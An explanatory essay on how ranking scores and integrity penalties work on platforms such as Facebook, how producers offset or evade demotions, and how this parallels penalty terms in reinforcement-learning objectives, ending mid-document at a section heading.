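# How content producers game penalties in ranking systems, and what this implies for AI objectives with penalty terms

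## How a ranking score with penalties works

A social media feed or a page of search results is an ordered list, and most large platforms order it by a number called the *ranking score*. Software computes this score for each item and each user, usually by adding up predictions of what the user will do with the item, and puts the highest-scoring items at the top. Platforms also lower the scores of items they judge harmful, misleading or of poor quality, and this reduction is called an *integrity penalty*. *Producers* are the people and organisations who gain when their content ranks high, such as publishers, political parties, individual creators and website owners. Some respond to a penalty by improving their content, while others find a way to recover the score without fixing the fault. Facebook, X and Google have all had to deal with the second group. Their experience is relevant to AI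 because developers train some AI systems on similar objectives, which subtract weighted penalties from a reward.

### From candidate posts to one number

Ranking begins with *candidate items*, which are all the items the system could show. *How does News Feed predict what you want to see?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021) describes how Facebook ranks more than a thousand posts for an invented user, Juan. The system first runs integrity checks on every post to work out which penalties might apply. A light, fast model then cuts the pool to about 500 posts, heavier models score those, and a last pass breaks up runs of similar items so that Juan does not get one video after another. Instagram works on a similar scale. According to Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*, a light model picks about 700 posts and the system scores about 500 of them.

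The scoring pass consists of predictions about actions. For each post, separate models estimate how likely Juan is to like it, comment on it, share it or linger over it. Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, puts the number of such models in Facebook's feed at over 100. They often disagree. Juan may be likelier to "like" the running video but likelier to comment on the article, so the platform needs a rule for merging the predictions. The usual rule is a weighted sum. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, give an example from leaked TikTok documents:

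score = P(like)·w_like + P(comment)·w_comment + E[playtime]·w_playtime + P(play)·w_play

P(like) is the predicted probability of a like, E[playtime] is the expected watching time, and each w is an *engagement weight*, the number that multiplies a prediction. Employees generally choose the weights by hand, using experiments, user surveys and their own judgement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which draws on a workshop with staff from seven platforms, describes working systems as having a weighted sum at their core, often with hundreds of further terms and adjustments around it.

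Suppose, using invented numbers, that a user has a 40% chance of liking a post, a 10% chance of commenting and a 4% chance of sharing, and that the weights for these actions are 5, 40 and 100. The post's total engagement score, E, is then 2 + 4 + 4 = 10.

E is a stand-in for what the user values, and not always a good one. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study that compared the stated values of 715 X users with their feeds. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts at odds with those values than posts in line with them. Many participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop had found that predicted engagement correlated negatively with their own platforms' measures of quality. A platform that ranked by E alone would therefore often promote material that it rates as poor.

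Lowering a score for low quality reduces engagement, at least at first. When YouTube lowered the scores of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks. By three months it had recovered and passed that of a comparison group. The figures come from a YouTube executive, as reported in a book, but they show a company accepting a short-term loss.

### What the penalty measures

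Before a platform can penalise an item, it has to measure what is wrong with it. A *detector* does this measuring, and can be a trained model, a fixed rule or a human check. Meta lists some of the inputs for Facebook, including whether a post probably contains nudity, whether fact-checkers have rated it false, what share of it is identical to other posts, and how popular a linked website is on Facebook compared with the internet as a whole. Detectors can also use reports from the public. For Instagram's Explore page, Meta (2023) filters posts with many user reports out of the viewing history it uses to find new candidates.

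Let h be the detector's output, from 0 (harmless) to 1. This is measured harm, which can be higher or lower than real harm. Platforms withhold details about their detectors because they know producers will try to widen the gap. Meta publishes less about its signals for problematic content than about its other signals. When Twitter (now X) released its ranking code in March 2023, it left out the training code for most of its policy-violation detectors for the same reason, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan noted in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

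### Four forms of penalty

The simplest penalty is *subtraction*:

S = E − w·h

S is the final score and w is the weight on measured harm. In *Instagram Explore*, the blogger ifding reproduces a formula of this type for Instagram, in which the predicted chance that a user will ask to "see less" lowers the score. That term measures annoyance, which is not quite the same as harm, but the arithmetic works the same way.

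In *multiplication* the platform scales the whole score down:

S = E·m, with m between 0 and 1

Facebook has at times halved the scores of certain posts, which corresponds to m = 0.5. Facebook (2020) published a related formula for Instagram, which multiplies the probability of a like, raised to one weight, by the probability that the user will *not* press "not interested", raised to another. As the probability of a "not interested" press approaches 1, the second factor approaches zero, and so does the product.

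Both of these are *demotions* when a platform uses them against harmful or low-quality content: the item ranks lower but stays in the list. *Exclusion above a threshold* takes it out of the list:

S = E if h ≤ t; no place in the ranking if h > t

Here t is the highest measured harm that the platform will tolerate. A code sample in Facebook's *Powered by AI* (2019) sets such a cut-off at 0.2 for the score from a model of what is "non-recommendable". In Meta's *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system*, integrity processes remove non-recommendable videos before ranking starts. TikTok makes some content ineligible for its main feed, For You, without necessarily deleting it. The categories of ineligible content in TikTok's *Terms of Service Report* (2026), which covers the second half of 2025, include misinformation, unoriginal content and gambling.

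The last form is a *penalty on the account or site*, which follows from the producer's record:

S = E·a(r)

Here r is the number of recorded violations, and a(r) is a multiplier that equals 1 for a clean record and shrinks as r grows. A *strike* is a recorded violation that counts for a set time. The multiplier applies to everything the account publishes, so violations also lower the scores of its harmless posts. The multiplier can also drop to zero. For example, under TikTok's 2024 guidelines, an account that repeatedly posted content ineligible for the For You feed could itself become ineligible.

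Real penalties mix these forms. In Meta's *Types of Content We Demote*, the size of a reduction can depend on both the detector's confidence and how often the poster has broken the rules, so w in the subtraction formula would rise with r. Meta's change log, *Content Distribution Guidelines*, shows that the company dropped its separate guideline on repeat violators in July 2025, along with a dozen others. The general page, updated on the same date, still lists past violations as a factor.

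### One post and three ways back

Take the post with E = 10, and suppose that the detector gives it h = 0.2 and that the platform uses subtraction with w = 20. Then

S = 10 − 20 × 0.2 = 6

The producer wants the lost 4 points back.

One way is to *raise engagement*. If the producer adds a provocative question and the chance of a comment goes from 10% to 20%, the comment term grows from 4 to 8. E rises to 14 and S to 10, the score the original post would have had without the penalty, though the harm has not changed. Producers do this in practice. Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) cites a former social media producer's account of Fox News deliberately posting divisive material because it drew comments.

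The producer can also *lower the measured harm*. Suppose the producer rewords the post so that the detector's output falls to 0.05 but the misleading claim remains. The penalty shrinks from 4 to 1, and S = 9. Similarly, lightly rewriting copied material would reduce the share of text identical to other posts without adding anything for the reader. TikTok's detectors search for modified versions of known audio clips and variations on listed keywords, presumably because people alter both to get past filters.

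The producer can also *change identity* by publishing the same post from an account or website with no record. This helps only where the penalty depends on the record. Suppose the weight of 20 applies to accounts with past violations and a clean account gets a weight of 10. From a new account, with E unchanged, the post scores 10 − 10 × 0.2 = 8. But E would probably fall, because Facebook's predictions draw on how many people follow a page and how they have treated its earlier posts, and a new page has no followers or earlier posts. In this example, switching accounts raises the score as long as E stays above 8. If the old account was also subject to a multiplier of 0.5, the producer could lose far more of its audience and still score higher from the new one. Platforms have rules against this. TikTok, for example, bans accounts that circumvent enforcement.

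*Gaming* means raising one's score without improving what the score should measure, and the numbers alone are not enough to identify it. A fall in h from 0.2 to 0.05 is what the platform wanted if the producer removed the false claim. If E rises because of a better photograph, the producer has not gamed the score, but the higher E can still offset the penalty for harm.

Where detectors rely on user reports, a producer can report competitors' posts instead of changing its own. Cunningham and colleagues note that users often report or block content strategically, to influence what other people see. Some platforms cap the effect of these signals, or score users on how trustworthy their reports are.

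A producer seldom needs all 4 points. Scores matter only for the order of posts, so if the next post up in the feed has a score of 7.5, an extra 1.6 points is enough to pass it.

### The trade-off rate

The *trade-off rate* between two terms in a score is the amount of one that compensates for one unit of the other. When the score subtracts w times measured harm from engagement, the rate is w points of engagement per unit of harm. With w = 20, 2 points of engagement offset each 0.1 of measured harm. The weights on different kinds of engagement also set trade-off rates. If a comment has a weight of 40 and a like has a weight of 5, one expected comment adds as much to the score as eight expected likes.

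Under multiplication the rate moves with the post. A multiplier of 0.6 and a subtraction of 4 both bring our post from 10 to 6. Apply them to a hit with E = 100, however, and subtraction leaves 96 while multiplication leaves 60. A subtracted penalty is thus a nuisance to an ordinary post and close to nothing for a very popular one, which is awkward if the platform's main worry is harmful content that spreads widely. Multiplication keeps its bite. It also reduces what each further point of engagement is worth, since at m = 0.6 the producer must find 10 points of E to gain 6 points of S. Under subtraction every point of E still counts in full. (Multiplication needs a positive score to work on. Half of −8 is −4, which is a promotion.)

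Producers can also offset a multiplicative penalty with more engagement. If a penalty halves our post's score from 10 to 5, doubling its engagement from 10 to 20 brings the score back to 10. This works at any starting level of engagement E, because 2E × 0.5 = E. How hard it is to double engagement depends on the producer and on the kind of engagement the weights favour.

Under exclusion, engagement can't make up for measured harm above the threshold. If the threshold is 0.15, a post at h = 0.2 stays out of the ranking whether E is 10 or 10 million. Popularity may even count against a doubtful post that is still in circulation, since TikTok's systems may send videos with many views to human moderators for another review. But exclusion gives producers a stronger reason to game the detector that measures h. Lowering h from 0.20 to 0.14 adds 1.2 points under our subtraction formula, but it adds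 the entire score of 10 under exclusion. Below the threshold, measured harm doesn't reduce the score, so a producer has no reason to lower h from 0.14 to zero.

All of these rates apply to measured harm. Suppose the 0.2 was accurate, and the producer then lowered the reading to 0.05 by rewording alone. The platform still subtracts 20 points per unit of h, but the post now loses 1 point for 0.2 of real harm. The effective penalty is therefore 5 points per unit of real harm, a quarter of what it was.

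A post's reach does not necessarily change in proportion to its score. Twitter's code showed that paying subscribers' posts had their scores multiplied by two to four. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan warned that the gain in reach could be smaller than twofold or larger than fourfold, because reach depends on how users react and how the system reacts to them in turn. Halving a score could likewise reduce reach by more or less than half. In a longer essay for the Institute, he simulated a post spreading from person to person while the platform made each user somewhat less likely to see it. A 10% reduction in that likelihood barely changed the final reach, but a 20% reduction cut it tenfold. Narayanan notes that the exact figures belong to a toy model, but in that model, a producer who undid only half of the 20% reduction would recover nearly all of the lost audience.

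### The same form in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a method of training an AI system by scoring what it does. The system follows a *policy*, the rule by which it chooses its actions or, if it is a chatbot, its answers. Each action or answer earns a *reward*, which is a number, and training adjusts the policy so that the average reward goes up. For some tasks, such as a game, the reward is easy to compute. For the quality of a written answer it is not, and developers often train a second model, a *reward model*, to predict how good an answer is, and use its output as the reward. If they also want less of something, say broken objects in a robot's path, they can measure it as a cost c and subtract it. Training then aims for the policy with the highest average of

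r − λ·c

where r is the reward and λ (lambda) is a weight. A cost term with a weight chosen in advance is a *fixed penalty*. Put E in place of r, w in place of λ and h in place of c, and the expression is the subtraction formula for a post. The two settings differ in what the number acts on. A ranking score sorts posts that outsiders have already made, and the outsiders decide for themselves how to respond; in reinforcement learning, the training process uses the number to change the policy directly.

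## Facebook's engagement weights and halved scores, 2017–2021

Outsiders know more about Facebook's ranking score than about most others because Frances Haugen, a former product manager there, gave internal documents, including memos on the score, to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021. Her lawyers gave Congress a redacted version, which 17 news organisations obtained. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin later published dozens of the originals in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. Many are notes by staff who wanted the ranking changed. They are good evidence of the weights and of what worried the people who worked with them, but weaker evidence of how common any particular problem was.

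### Points for each interaction

Facebook users commented, liked and reshared less during 2017, and the company wanted to reverse the trend. In January 2018 it announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), meaning exchanges between friends, relatives and members of the same group. Internally, MSI was a points system. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* gives the values at launch. A like earned 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without added text 5, a reply to an event invitation 15, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare 30. To count as significant, a comment needed at least five different tokens (roughly, words). Facebook then multiplied the points by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A stranger's significant comment therefore earned 9 points and a stranger's like 0.3.

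Staff built the first version in just over a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also ran experiments that gave some posts a few more likes and others a few more comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write. The weights therefore partly reflected how well each kind of feedback kept people posting. Jenna Burrell of the research organisation Data & Society told Metz that the research looked limited, since the note on it did not mention asking people about the content of posts. A Facebook spokeswoman replied that "significant" research lay behind the metric and that the company had tested several versions.

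At first, MSI worked by Facebook's own measures. Hagey and Horwitz report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that tests in August 2018 showed it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. But that same summer, many users said in Facebook's surveys that the quality of their feeds had gone down.

The weights changed often. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, traced them through the documents:

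| What the score counted | Weight |
|---|---|
| Any reaction emoji | 5 likes in 2017, 4 in 2018, 1.5 in 2020 |
| "Angry" from September 2020 | 0 |
| "Love" from September 2020 | 2 likes |
| Replies to a post | up to 30 likes |
| Single-character comment | 15 likes, then 0 from autumn 2020 |
| Live video | up to 600, then at most 60 after the Capitol riot of January 2021 |

Some of these weights had little to do with what users valued. Facebook tended to set very high weights on new features it wanted people to adopt, such as live video. According to an internal document, live video's weight of 600 helped cause "ultra-rapid virality for several low quality viral videos". The company was vaguer in public, telling the news site Mashable in 2017 that reactions counted "a little more than likes" when they counted five times as much.

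### Why halving a score left some posts at the top

Halving the score (m = 0.5) did what the company wanted for most posts. The average post scored a few hundred. Suppose the posts competing for a place near the top of someone's feed score about 300, and a flagged post scores 400. Halving its score to 200 puts it below the others, probably too far down for the user to reach.

In 2019 a Facebook data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts had reached a billion. A demotion that halved such a score would still leave 500 million, so a flagged post that ranked first would stay ahead of a post scoring 300. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," wrote one employee, using Facebook's term for content about politics and social issues.

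Because only the order of scores matters, a multiplier m moves the flagged post below its strongest rival, which scores T, only when

E·m < T, or equivalently E < T/m

With m = 0.5, the flagged post falls below T only if it starts below 2T. Halving can therefore demote a post only if it leads its rivals by a factor of less than two. A multiplier takes more points from a popular post, but a post with a billion points that loses 500 million still stays ahead of a rival with 300. Facebook would have had to halve the billion 22 times to bring it below 300.

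Merrill and Oremus do not identify which terms allowed a score to reach a billion. If every term were a probability times a weight, even a thousand terms at the highest weight in the record, 600, would add up to no more than 600,000. Some part of the score must have worked differently, perhaps by applying successive multipliers or by predicting the number of interactions, which has no upper limit, instead of a probability. One candidate is "downstream MSI", which raised a post's score if the system expected people to comment on it or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares.

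Three possible fixes are to cut a flagged post's score by more, cap the score, or exclude the post. The table shows how each would affect two flagged posts, one ordinary and one extremely viral, when harmless competing posts score 300. The cap of 1,000 is hypothetical.

| Treatment | Ordinary post | Viral post |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 1,000,000,000 |
| Halving | 200 | 500,000,000 |
| 90% cut | 40 | 100,000,000 |
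| Cap at 1,000, then halving | 200 | 500 |
| Exclusion | not shown | not shown |

A larger cut would not help much. Facebook knew this by October 2019, when an internal report, cited by BNN Bloomberg, found that demoting harmful content by even 90% would not noticeably reduce the promotion of some posts. The larger cut would also do the most damage to harmless posts of ordinary popularity that detectors flag by mistake. A 90% cut would lower such a post's score from 400 to 40, and it would nearly disappear, while the viral post that prompted the larger cut would keep its place.

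A cap changes the problem, because it sets a highest possible score for any demoted post. With a cap of C, that score is C·m, or 500 here. This still beats a rival at 300. If Facebook wanted every halved post to fall below 300, it would need a cap under 600. The order of the two steps matters too: if the software halves first and caps second, the viral post goes from a billion to 500 million and then to 1,000, exactly where it would have been without the demotion. A cap has a cost for harmless content, since all posts above it tie and the platform needs some other way to order its biggest hits. It does mean that once a post reaches the cap, its producer gains nothing from further engagement. (Unbounded rewards raise a similar difficulty in AI training.)

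After the riot, Facebook capped the weight on live video at 60. This cut the maximum contribution from live video tenfold, for good and bad videos alike, but it didn't cap the total score, because the other terms could still grow.

Only exclusion keeps the viral post out of the feed regardless of its score. It also removes the harmless post that the detector flagged by mistake, so the harm it does depends on the detector's accuracy. Facebook's detectors were inconsistent. Cameron and colleagues list a 2021 internal warning that certain demotions were less accurate than they should have been, partly because the system relied on web addresses.

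Halving a post's score failed even when producers did nothing clever, because a popular enough post could still rank high with half its score. Producers had a reason to aim for popularity anyway, since bad content could earn a great deal of engagement under these weights.

### What producers did with the weights

The best-documented case of gaming used trivial comments. A comment of a single full stop counted for as much as 15 likes, half the top weight for a thoughtful reply. Merrill and Oremus describe such comments as a tactic "often used to game the system". A hypothetical page that persuaded 200 followers to type a full stop would add as much to its post's score as 3,000 likes would, without any conversation. In autumn 2020 Facebook stopped counting single-character comments to shut the tactic out, which is good evidence that people used it, although no published figure shows how many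 did.

BuzzFeed, an online publisher, had built its business on viral posts. In autumn 2018 its chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed a senior Facebook official to say that the most divisive material was doing best. His example was a post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had collected 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. The points system scored arguments the same way as other conversations. At the launch values, 16,000 significant comments were worth 480,000 points, or 144,000 after the 0.3 multiplier if all of them were between strangers.

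Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had a grievance, since its traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018 compared with the previous six months. His statement describes an incentive but does not establish how much divisive material BuzzFeed made because of the change. Facebook's own data supported his claim about the incentive. An internal memo of November 2018 found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and a check of 13 other popular publishers and domains showed that the pattern extended well beyond BuzzFeed. The memo predicted, rather than observed, that some publishers would "take the path that maximizes profits".

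The claims about political parties are more dramatic and harder to check. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported on what European parties had told the company. The social media team of one Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative, and explicitly blamed the algorithm. Spanish parties said that they tried not to attack their opponents but "ultimately 'you use what works'". The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Some parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

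All of this is testimony from anonymous parties. The 80% is one party's estimate of its own output, and no one has published a count of its posts before and after January 2018. A party that campaigns negatively also has an obvious motive to blame the platform. But the parties were admitting to behaviour they themselves thought harmful, and their accounts fit what Facebook was finding about negative comments and clicks. I would not be surprised if the accounts were broadly true, but the exact shift is uncertain.

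Outside measurements do not settle the matter. Constella Intelligence, a digital risk firm, found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics and society rose by 43% over 15 months. But the period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, which would have raised tempers under any ranking. Pew Research Center's *‘Love’ reaction steadily overcomes ‘anger’ as response to lawmakers’ posts on Facebook* (2020) covered nearly 1.3 million posts from 1,385 accounts of members of Congress. It found that the angry share of reactions peaked in late 2017, just before MSI, then declined, and grew again in 2020. The study measured how readers reacted, not how lawmakers wrote, so it cannot refute the Polish party's claim. But it does count against the idea that the new metric made all political content on Facebook steadily angrier.

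BuzzFeed and the parties described responding to engagement weights, and neither said it was trying to recover from a demotion. The same is true of the full stops. These cases are evidence that producers notice what a score rewards, which is the first of the ways to offset a penalty, but they do not show anyone trying to offset one.

### Taking away a reward

From April 2019, an angry reaction could count both for and against a post. Each one still added as much to the score as four likes, but a new mechanism demoted posts that drew a disproportionate number of angry reactions. It is unclear from the documents where Facebook used this mechanism and what effect it had. Facebook's data scientists had found angry reactions to be "much more frequent" on political and health misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news.

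Nieman Lab (2021) quotes a staffer who asked early on whether a weight of five would bring more controversial content into the feed. From July 2019, staff circulated proposals to lower the weight of the angry reaction. Colleagues reasonably objected that anger is a normal emotion and that posts that provoke it can matter to protest movements against corrupt governments. The final choice in 2020 was between 0 and 0.5. According to Metz, staff asked the communications department which would be easier to defend in public, and settled on 0.

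Company data scientists found that after the change in September 2020, users saw less misinformation, "disturbing" content and graphic violence. Activity on Facebook did not fall, so the change involved no trade-off between safety and engagement, which people inside the company had debated for years.

Removing a reward can succeed where a penalty fails, because a demotion affects only the posts that a detector catches. When the weight on angry reactions goes to zero, every post that depended on them loses those points, however high its score, including misleading posts that no fact-checker has seen. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal plan for countries at risk of violence, made this case for "content-agnostic" changes. It proposed dropping downstream MSI for all content in those countries, since the detector for civic posts missed many of the posts it was meant to find.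 Facebook had already dropped it for civic and health posts in spring 2020, after tests showed less false content, but Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, did not want a broader change if it reduced engagement.

In *Ranked Feeds and the Harms They Pose* (2022), Massachi, who had worked on Facebook's civic integrity team, compares engagement ranking to gravity and each restriction to a small dam in front of a river. Massachi argues that the more a platform blocks a rewarding behaviour, the more others gain by finding a way round the block, so the platform should change what it rewards.

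Critics of the press coverage thought it exaggerated the importance of the angry reaction. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that Merrill and Oremus implied Facebook had singled out anger, when all five reactions had the same weight. Reason (2021) pointed out that users clicked "love" about 11 billion times a week and "angry" 429 million times, so love contributed some 25 times as many points in total. This comparison is correct and refutes the idea that Facebook's formula favoured anger over affection. It is weaker evidence about misinformation, because a reaction that is rare across the whole feed can still supply a large share of the points for the posts where it clusters. Facebook's research found that angry reactions clustered on bad posts.

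A more serious difficulty is that Facebook changed several weights at about the same time, including those for love reactions and one-character comments, so some of the fall in misinformation may have come from the other changes. The fall could also have been small, since the published accounts give no effect sizes.

Facebook later made a bigger change and stopped using comments and shares to rank civic posts. According to the Wall Street Journal's account, quoted in Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale*, complaints about misinformation rose, donations through Facebook's fundraising tool fell in the first half of 2022, and users disliked the change. This probably went worse than removing angry reactions because those were a fairly good sign of a bad post. People comment on and share good reporting as well as rubbish, so a platform that ignores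 those actions loses information about both. Facebook's later changes affected news more widely. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) used reactions to publishers' posts as a proxy for how many people saw them, and found that news became less visible over those years.

Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president of engineering, said that with any optimisation "there's going to be some ways that it gets exploited", and that the company had an integrity team to find and reduce them. Andy Stone, a spokesman, rejected the larger accusation, saying that partisan divisions in the US had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Both replies are reasonable, but Backstrom's relies on the integrity team, and the most viral posts could still rank highly after the team demoted them.

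### The ranking fault of 2021–2022

A software bug can also stop demotions from working. In October 2021 Facebook engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the feed. Posts from accounts that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught spreading false claims were getting more distribution instead of less, and their views rose by as much as 30% worldwide. The engineers could not find the cause. The surge died down after a few weeks but kept returning until they fixed the bug on 11 March 2022. The Verge obtained the internal report and described it in *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022). The report called the episode a "massive ranking failure" and estimated that up to half of all News Feed views had been exposed to possible "integrity risks". The systems had also failed to properly demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. The bug dated from 2019 but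 had no noticeable effect for more than two years.

Producers had not gamed the system here, and The Verge found no sign of malice. The last step, lowering the post in the feed, could fail even while the detectors worked and the rules stayed the same. The 30% figure is also a rare clue to how much demotion reduces reach. If the fault switched demotions off completely for these accounts, a 30% rise would mean that working demotions normally cut their views by about 23%, well under half. The failure may have been partial, in which case the normal effect was larger.

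Meta confirmed the fault but disputed its importance. Its spokesman Joe Osborne said there had been inconsistencies on five occasions, with "small, temporary increases to internal metrics", and that the bug had not affected the deletion of content. He also said that very few posts were eligible for demotion in the first place. Carpenter (2022), in *Another Facebook mishap proves it’s too big to manage*, noted that Osborne offered no data for this claim, and that the internal report did not show how many harmful posts had benefited or how many extra views they had received. "Up to half of views" measures exposure to a risk, and could be compatible with little additional harm.

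The public learned of the fault from a leak about three weeks after Meta fixed it. Meta's public log of changes and corrections to its demotions has entries for December 2021, March 2022 and June 2022, but none of them covers the fault.

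## Facebook's penalties on clickbait and engagement bait, 2014–2018

BuzzFeed and the Polish party were responding to rewards, but publishers that relied on clickbait also faced penalties. From 2014, Facebook announced a series of demotions aimed at how these publishers wrote their posts. *Clickbait* is a headline that gets people to click by withholding or exaggerating what the story contains. *Engagement bait* is a post that asks for likes, votes, comments or shares in order to rank higher. Facebook explained roughly what each detector measured, so we can work out what a producer could have changed with little effort. It did not disclose how large the demotions were.

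### Time spent away from Facebook

A headline that hides the point of a story attracts clicks, and in 2014 clicks pushed a post up the feed. But 80% of the time, people in a Facebook survey preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article (El-Arini and Tang, 2014, *News Feed FYI*). From August 2014, Facebook therefore measured what readers did after clicking, and treated an immediate return to the feed as a sign of disappointment. It also compared the number of clicks with the number of likes, comments and shares, on the theory that satisfied readers are more likely to react.

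Neither signal depended on the headline's wording, so a publisher could not avoid the penalty by rephrasing it. But a quick return is a poor measure of disappointment, since someone who wants a football score needs only five seconds. Digiday, a trade publication, pointed out that the rule might hurt publishers that deliver news efficiently. A publisher could also keep a misleading headline and lengthen visits by splitting the article across several pages or putting the answer at the bottom. It could raise the ratio of likes to clicks by asking for likes. Facebook knew about that tactic, since it had reduced "like-baiting" posts four months earlier, according to The Next Web's *Facebook cleans up News Feed by reducing click-bait headlines* (2014). It is unknown how many publishers tried either tactic.

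Upworthy, a site that made its name with clickbait headlines, is the usual example of the penalty's power. *All the News That's Fit to Click* (Munger, 2019) reports that Upworthy had over 80 million visitors a month within two years of its founding in March 2012, but only 20 million by November 2014. Munger blames a Facebook penalty announced in November 2013. But Facebook announced its measure of time away nine months later, so that measure can explain only the last part of the fall. An earlier ranking change may have caused the rest. Competition may also have contributed, as other sites soon copied Upworthy's style.

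### From Pages to single posts

Two years later, Facebook conceded that publishers were still relying on clickbait. *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* (Peysakhovich and Hendrix, 2016) describes a new detector that analyzed the headline itself. Staff sorted tens of thousands of headlines by whether they withheld information needed to understand the story and whether they exaggerated. Software then identified phrases that were common in clickbait and rare elsewhere, much as an email spam filter does. Peysakhovich and Hendrix's examples include "You'll Never Believe Who Tripped and Fell on the Red Carpet…"

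Facebook penalised web domains and Pages (the public profiles of publishers and other organisations) that consistently posted clickbait, ranking their links lower in the feed until they stopped. A large publisher could lose a good deal, since its honest stories could drop too. But it could easily avoid the penalty by withholding the same fact without using a stock phrase, or by mixing clickbait with enough plain headlines that it didn't count as a consistent offender.

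Facebook closed off the second of these in May 2017, when it began to demote individual posts as well. Babu, Liu and Zhang (2017) report in *New Updates to Reduce Clickbait Headlines* that the company now had hundreds of thousands of labelled headlines. It also detected headlines that withheld information separately from those that exaggerated, because this worked better than looking for both at once. Publishers could still reword their headlines to avoid detection, since both the 2016 and 2017 changes relied partly on lists of phrases, as Nieman Lab noted. Facebook was also only starting to test the new detectors in languages other than English, and did not extend the demotion to Hindi until July 2018 or to Bengali until that December.

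### Headlines after the change

The old style of headline did lose its reach. *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines on Polarization, Trust and Learning* (Munger, Luca and colleagues, 2019) cites figures from the content-tracking company BuzzSumo. Before the 2017 change, the top "information gap" headlines, which withhold the point of the story, got millions of shares on Facebook, but afterwards only two got more than 200,000.

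Shares of the average article also fell, from 8 in 2015 to 4, according to BuzzSumo figures reported by Nieman Lab. A similar halving would take a headline from 2 million shares to 1 million, so the general decline does not explain a drop below 200,000 unless the most viral articles lost far more than the average one. It is also hard to attribute the drop to the clickbait penalty alone, because *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* lists two other ranking changes that concerned links, on 10 May and 30 June 2017, before and after the clickbait update on 17 May. Nor do BuzzSumo's counts show whether shares fell because Facebook demoted these headlines or because publishers stopped writing them.

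Munger and Luca's team argue that a different style took over, which they call "partisan emotional clickbait". A headline saying that the other party is furious about some piece of news withholds nothing, so a detector that looks for missing information would not flag it. BuzzSumo did report more partisan sharing. The team also rely on a BuzzSumo study of 100 million headlines in which, as Nieman Lab reported, "will make you" was by far the most successful phrase on Facebook, and "make you cry" did well. They place this study after Facebook's changes, but according to getAbstract the sample ran from 1 March to 10 May 2017, ending a week before Facebook began to demote single posts. The study may therefore show how publishers wrote under the 2016 penalty, but it can't show how they adapted to the 2017 one.

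*What we learned from the top headlines of July 2018* (2018), by NewsWhip, another analytics company, provides better evidence on that point. It found that 30 of the 100 English-language stories with the most engagement on Facebook that month came from low-quality clickbait sites, many of them little more than website templates. One headline, which said that a whole family had "exploded in horror" after letting a child use a mobile phone at a petrol station, gave away the whole story and used none of the familiar formulas. Without a count for an earlier month, we can't tell whether such sites' share of the top stories had risen or fallen, but they were still drawing high engagement more than a year after Facebook began demoting individual posts with exaggerated headlines.

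The longer trend is also discouraging. In *The evolution of online news headlines*, Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) studied about 40 million headlines from English-language outlets over two decades. According to the Max Planck Society's *Journalism*, they found that headlines had become longer, more negative and more like clickbait at outlets of every quality. The trend does not prove that Facebook's penalties failed, because these headlines also had to compete well outside Facebook.

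Headlines that appeal to partisan emotion are not necessarily more harmful than headlines that withhold facts. Munger, Luca and their co-authors had people read the same economic news story under either a partisan emotional headline or a plain one, and found no effect on hostility between parties, trust in the media or how much readers remembered. But participants read only one story, once, and repeated exposure might have a larger effect.

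### Asking for likes

In December 2017 Facebook announced penalties for engagement bait. Silverman and Huang (2017), in *Fighting Engagement Bait on Facebook*, give the example "LIKE this if you're an Aries!" and explain that staff had sorted hundreds of thousands of posts to train a detector. Snopes (2017) lists other kinds from the announcement, such as "vote baiting", in which a post uses reaction emojis as an informal poll. Vote baiting was effective because a reaction emoji then counted as much as five likes in the ranking score.

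Facebook immediately began demoting individual posts that used engagement bait. It phased in a stricter demotion for pages that used the tactic repeatedly, over several weeks, to give publishers "time to adapt". Posts asking for help, advice or recommendations were exempt, so that an appeal about a missing child, for example, would not be demoted. Facebook also imposed heavier penalties on repeat offenders for misinformation.

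The easiest response was to delete the request for engagement, as Facebook wanted. A producer who wanted to keep the extra engagement could instead disguise the request as a plea for advice, or move it somewhere the detector did not cover. Facebook extended the demotion to comments in November 2018 and to the audio of videos in January 2019. This suggests that some producers had put their requests there, though the company may just have been widening its coverage.

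Facebook introduced the MSI points system weeks after it began penalizing engagement bait. The new weights made comments more valuable just as the penalty made it riskier to ask for them.

### What happened to news sites' traffic

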